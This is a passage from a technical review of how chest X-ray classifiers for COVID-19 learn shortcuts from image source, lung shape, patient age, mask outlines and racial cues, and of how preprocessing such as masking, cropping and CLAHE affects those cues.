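File compression is one such step. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of eight by eight pixels and discards some of the fine detail in each, which can leave faint block edges and smoother textures. Dack and Dai tried to rule this out by saving all four archives as JPEG files at the same size and with the same compression setting. The network still identified the source almost perfectly. But the conversion can't undo earlier processing, so traces of that processing may have remained.

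Fine noise and compression traces can't be the whole explanation either. Dack and Dai shrank the lung crops to 64 × 64 pixels and then to 32 × 32. This should remove most fine detail, and a radiologist could hardly read an image that small, but the F1 was still 0.97 and 0.94.

Dack and Dai also tried to make the archives harder to tell apart by randomly altering the images during training. Their supplement lists 13 kinds of change, including added noise, smoothing, sharpening, shifts in brightness and contrast, and histogram distortions. The network still identified the source with an F1 of 0.98 on lung crops and 0.97 on lung-and-heart images. This is discouraging for the use of random changes to hide the source, but the network was trained to identify the source and so learned cues that survived the changes. A network trained to detect disease might rely less on a weakened source cue if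 the lungs contained a more useful one.

### The size and shape of the lungs

A mask removes the tissue around the lungs but preserves their outline. To test how much shape alone reveals, Dack and Dai reduced each X-ray to thin white contours of 14 anatomical structures on a black background. The ResNet-50 identified the source from these contours with an F1 of 0.89. The lung outline alone would reveal less, because the contours also included structures such as the heart and diaphragm.

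The lungs differ in size between archives, at least relative to the frame. The left lung fills 16.8% of the average PadChest image and 12.2% of the average CheXpert image, with standard deviations of 4.4 and 3.6 percentage points. If the sizes are roughly normally distributed, the left lung's share of the image alone separates the two archives with an AUC of about 0.79. Cropping to the lungs and rescaling would remove much of this size difference, but not differences in shape.

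Dack and Dai conclude that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant to the bias and that intensity and texture drive it. Their results support only the weaker claim that a network with access to texture doesn't need shape. An F1 of 0.89 from contours suggests that a network could use shape instead if the texture cue were removed.

Lung shape matters most when one class consists of children. *Visualization and Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Network Predictions in Detecting Pneumonia* describes the ChestXRay archive as containing X-rays of children aged 1 to 5. This archive supplied the negatives for many early COVID-19 classifiers, while the COVID-19 patients were nearly all adults. A network that learned to label small children as negative would therefore make almost no mistakes in training.

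Masking doesn't hide a child's age. *A review on lung boundary detection in chest X-rays* describes a group that measured how lung shape differs with age and adapted its segmentation method to children accordingly. A U-Net trained mostly on adults may make characteristic errors on children's lungs, which would add another cue. If the software then enlarges a child's lungs to adult size, their vessels, ribs and noise appear at a different scale. The Turin networks, which apparently recognised over 99% of the ChestXRay negatives after equalization and masking, could have used any of these cues.

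The children's X-rays are also all AP views, which among adults are more typical of COVID-19 patients. A network trained with ChestXRay as the source of negatives could therefore learn to treat an AP view as a sign that the patient doesn't have COVID-19, which would be misleading in a hospital for adults.

Adjusting grey levels cannot correct for age. The only reliable remedy is to exclude children, as Bassi and Attux did, but adult ages also differ between archives. In the PA images that Rafferty and Rajan selected, 63% of the PadChest patients were over 65, compared with 12% in the NIH archive. With equal numbers of images from each, a program given only whether the patient was over 65 could identify the correct archive 75% of the time. Age is probably less visible in the lungs of adults than in those of small children, but a network could still improve its score by estimating age if the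 positives in a mixed-source dataset were older.

### The outline of the mask

Disease can also change the outline of the U-Net's lung mask by obscuring the lung border. Griner (2023), in *The Development and Optimization of a Deep-Learning Strategy for COVID-19 Classification*, distinguishes two kinds of shadow that COVID-19 causes. Ground-glass opacity is a haze through which organ borders remain visible. Consolidation is denser and hides those borders, so it is more likely to leave a dent in the mask.

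In *CheXpercept* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models perceive damage in chest X-rays, strict lung masks could cut off consolidation that extended slightly past the lung border. The benchmark solved this by adding the outlined area of disease to the mask. That works for a benchmark in which experts have already checked the outline, but it would be a mistake in a diagnostic classifier. The location of the disease isn't known in advance, and a mask extended only in sick patients would reveal the diagnosis.

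A dent in the mask is partly a legitimate clue, since dense pneumonia caused it. But it would not distinguish COVID-19 from other severe pneumonia, and its size depends on the U-Net. Mask quality can also depend on the source. Judging by the Dice coefficients, Teixeira and colleagues' U-Net had more than twice as much error on the Cohen collection as on three older datasets. Because the Cohen collection supplied most of the COVID-19 positives, a classifier could learn to associate slightly wrong outlines with the disease.

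There is little evidence that classifiers use the mask's outline. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, warn that the abrupt change from grey to black at a mask's edge could become a shortcut, but they didn't test it separately. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues found that rectangular masks gave similar results to lung-shaped ones, though only on images with the lungs removed. Training a classifier on the masks alone, as white shapes on black, would test directly whether they predict COVID-19. Repeating that test on data from a single source would show how much of the outline's information comes from disease.

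### The same fixes tested on racial cues

Sutariya and Petersen mainly asked whether preprocessing could stop networks from using race as a shortcut. Earlier studies they cite found that networks can identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with high accuracy, although radiologists can't. The grey-level histogram alone is enough to predict race better than chance. Race therefore resembles source signal in that its cues are spread over the whole image.

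One study trained a DenseNet-121 to detect diseases, using 34,400 MIMIC-CXR images, one per patient. It compared unprocessed images with lung masking, lung cropping and CLAHE, training each version five times. The masks had a generous margin of 60 pixels on a 1,024-pixel image. To measure how much the network had learned about race, the study froze it and trained only a new final layer to predict race from its features. The external test used 51,627 CheXpert images.

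| Preprocessing | Race AUC, internal | Race AUC, external | Disease AUC, internal | Disease AUC, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Lung masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Lung cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which lowered the race AUC on the external test by 0.030 and hardly affected diagnosis. That drop is larger than the variation between repeated runs. But cropping didn't change the race AUC on the internal test, so it can't simply have removed racial cues from the images. Similarly, the average gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 on the external test with cropping, but rose from 0.033 to 0.035 on the internal one.

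The CLAHE result applies most directly to source signal. CLAHE changed neither of the race scores, as expected if the cues lie mainly in the arrangement of the greys. It likewise did not change the results on PadChest images without lungs. However, Sutariya and Petersen used only one setting and suggest testing other tile sizes and contrast limits.

The race scores themselves are harder to apply to mixed-source COVID-19 datasets. They measure how much information about race a network retained when it was trained to classify disease, whereas a source-classification test trains a network to find every available cue to the source. An AUC of 0.57 after masking therefore doesn't mean that the masked images contained little information about race. Race also predicted the diagnosis only weakly in these data, so learning it would have helped the network little. In a mixed-source COVID-19 dataset,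 the source can predict the label perfectly, so training strongly favors using any trace of it that remains.

Masking lowered the external disease AUC by 0.046, whereas Bassi and colleagues found that it helped on external COVID-19 images. The training data probably explain the difference. All the MIMIC-CXR images come from one hospital, so masking had no background differences between archives to remove, and no benefit to offset its drawbacks. Lost signs of disease can't be the main drawback, because the internal score fell by only 0.005. The masks may have fitted the CheXpert images less well, or the network may have learned something about the mask edges in MIMIC-CXR that didn't hold in CheXpert. Sutariya and Petersen suggest filling the masked area with plausible tissue, or using networks designed to ignore missing pixels, so that the network has no artificial edge to learn.
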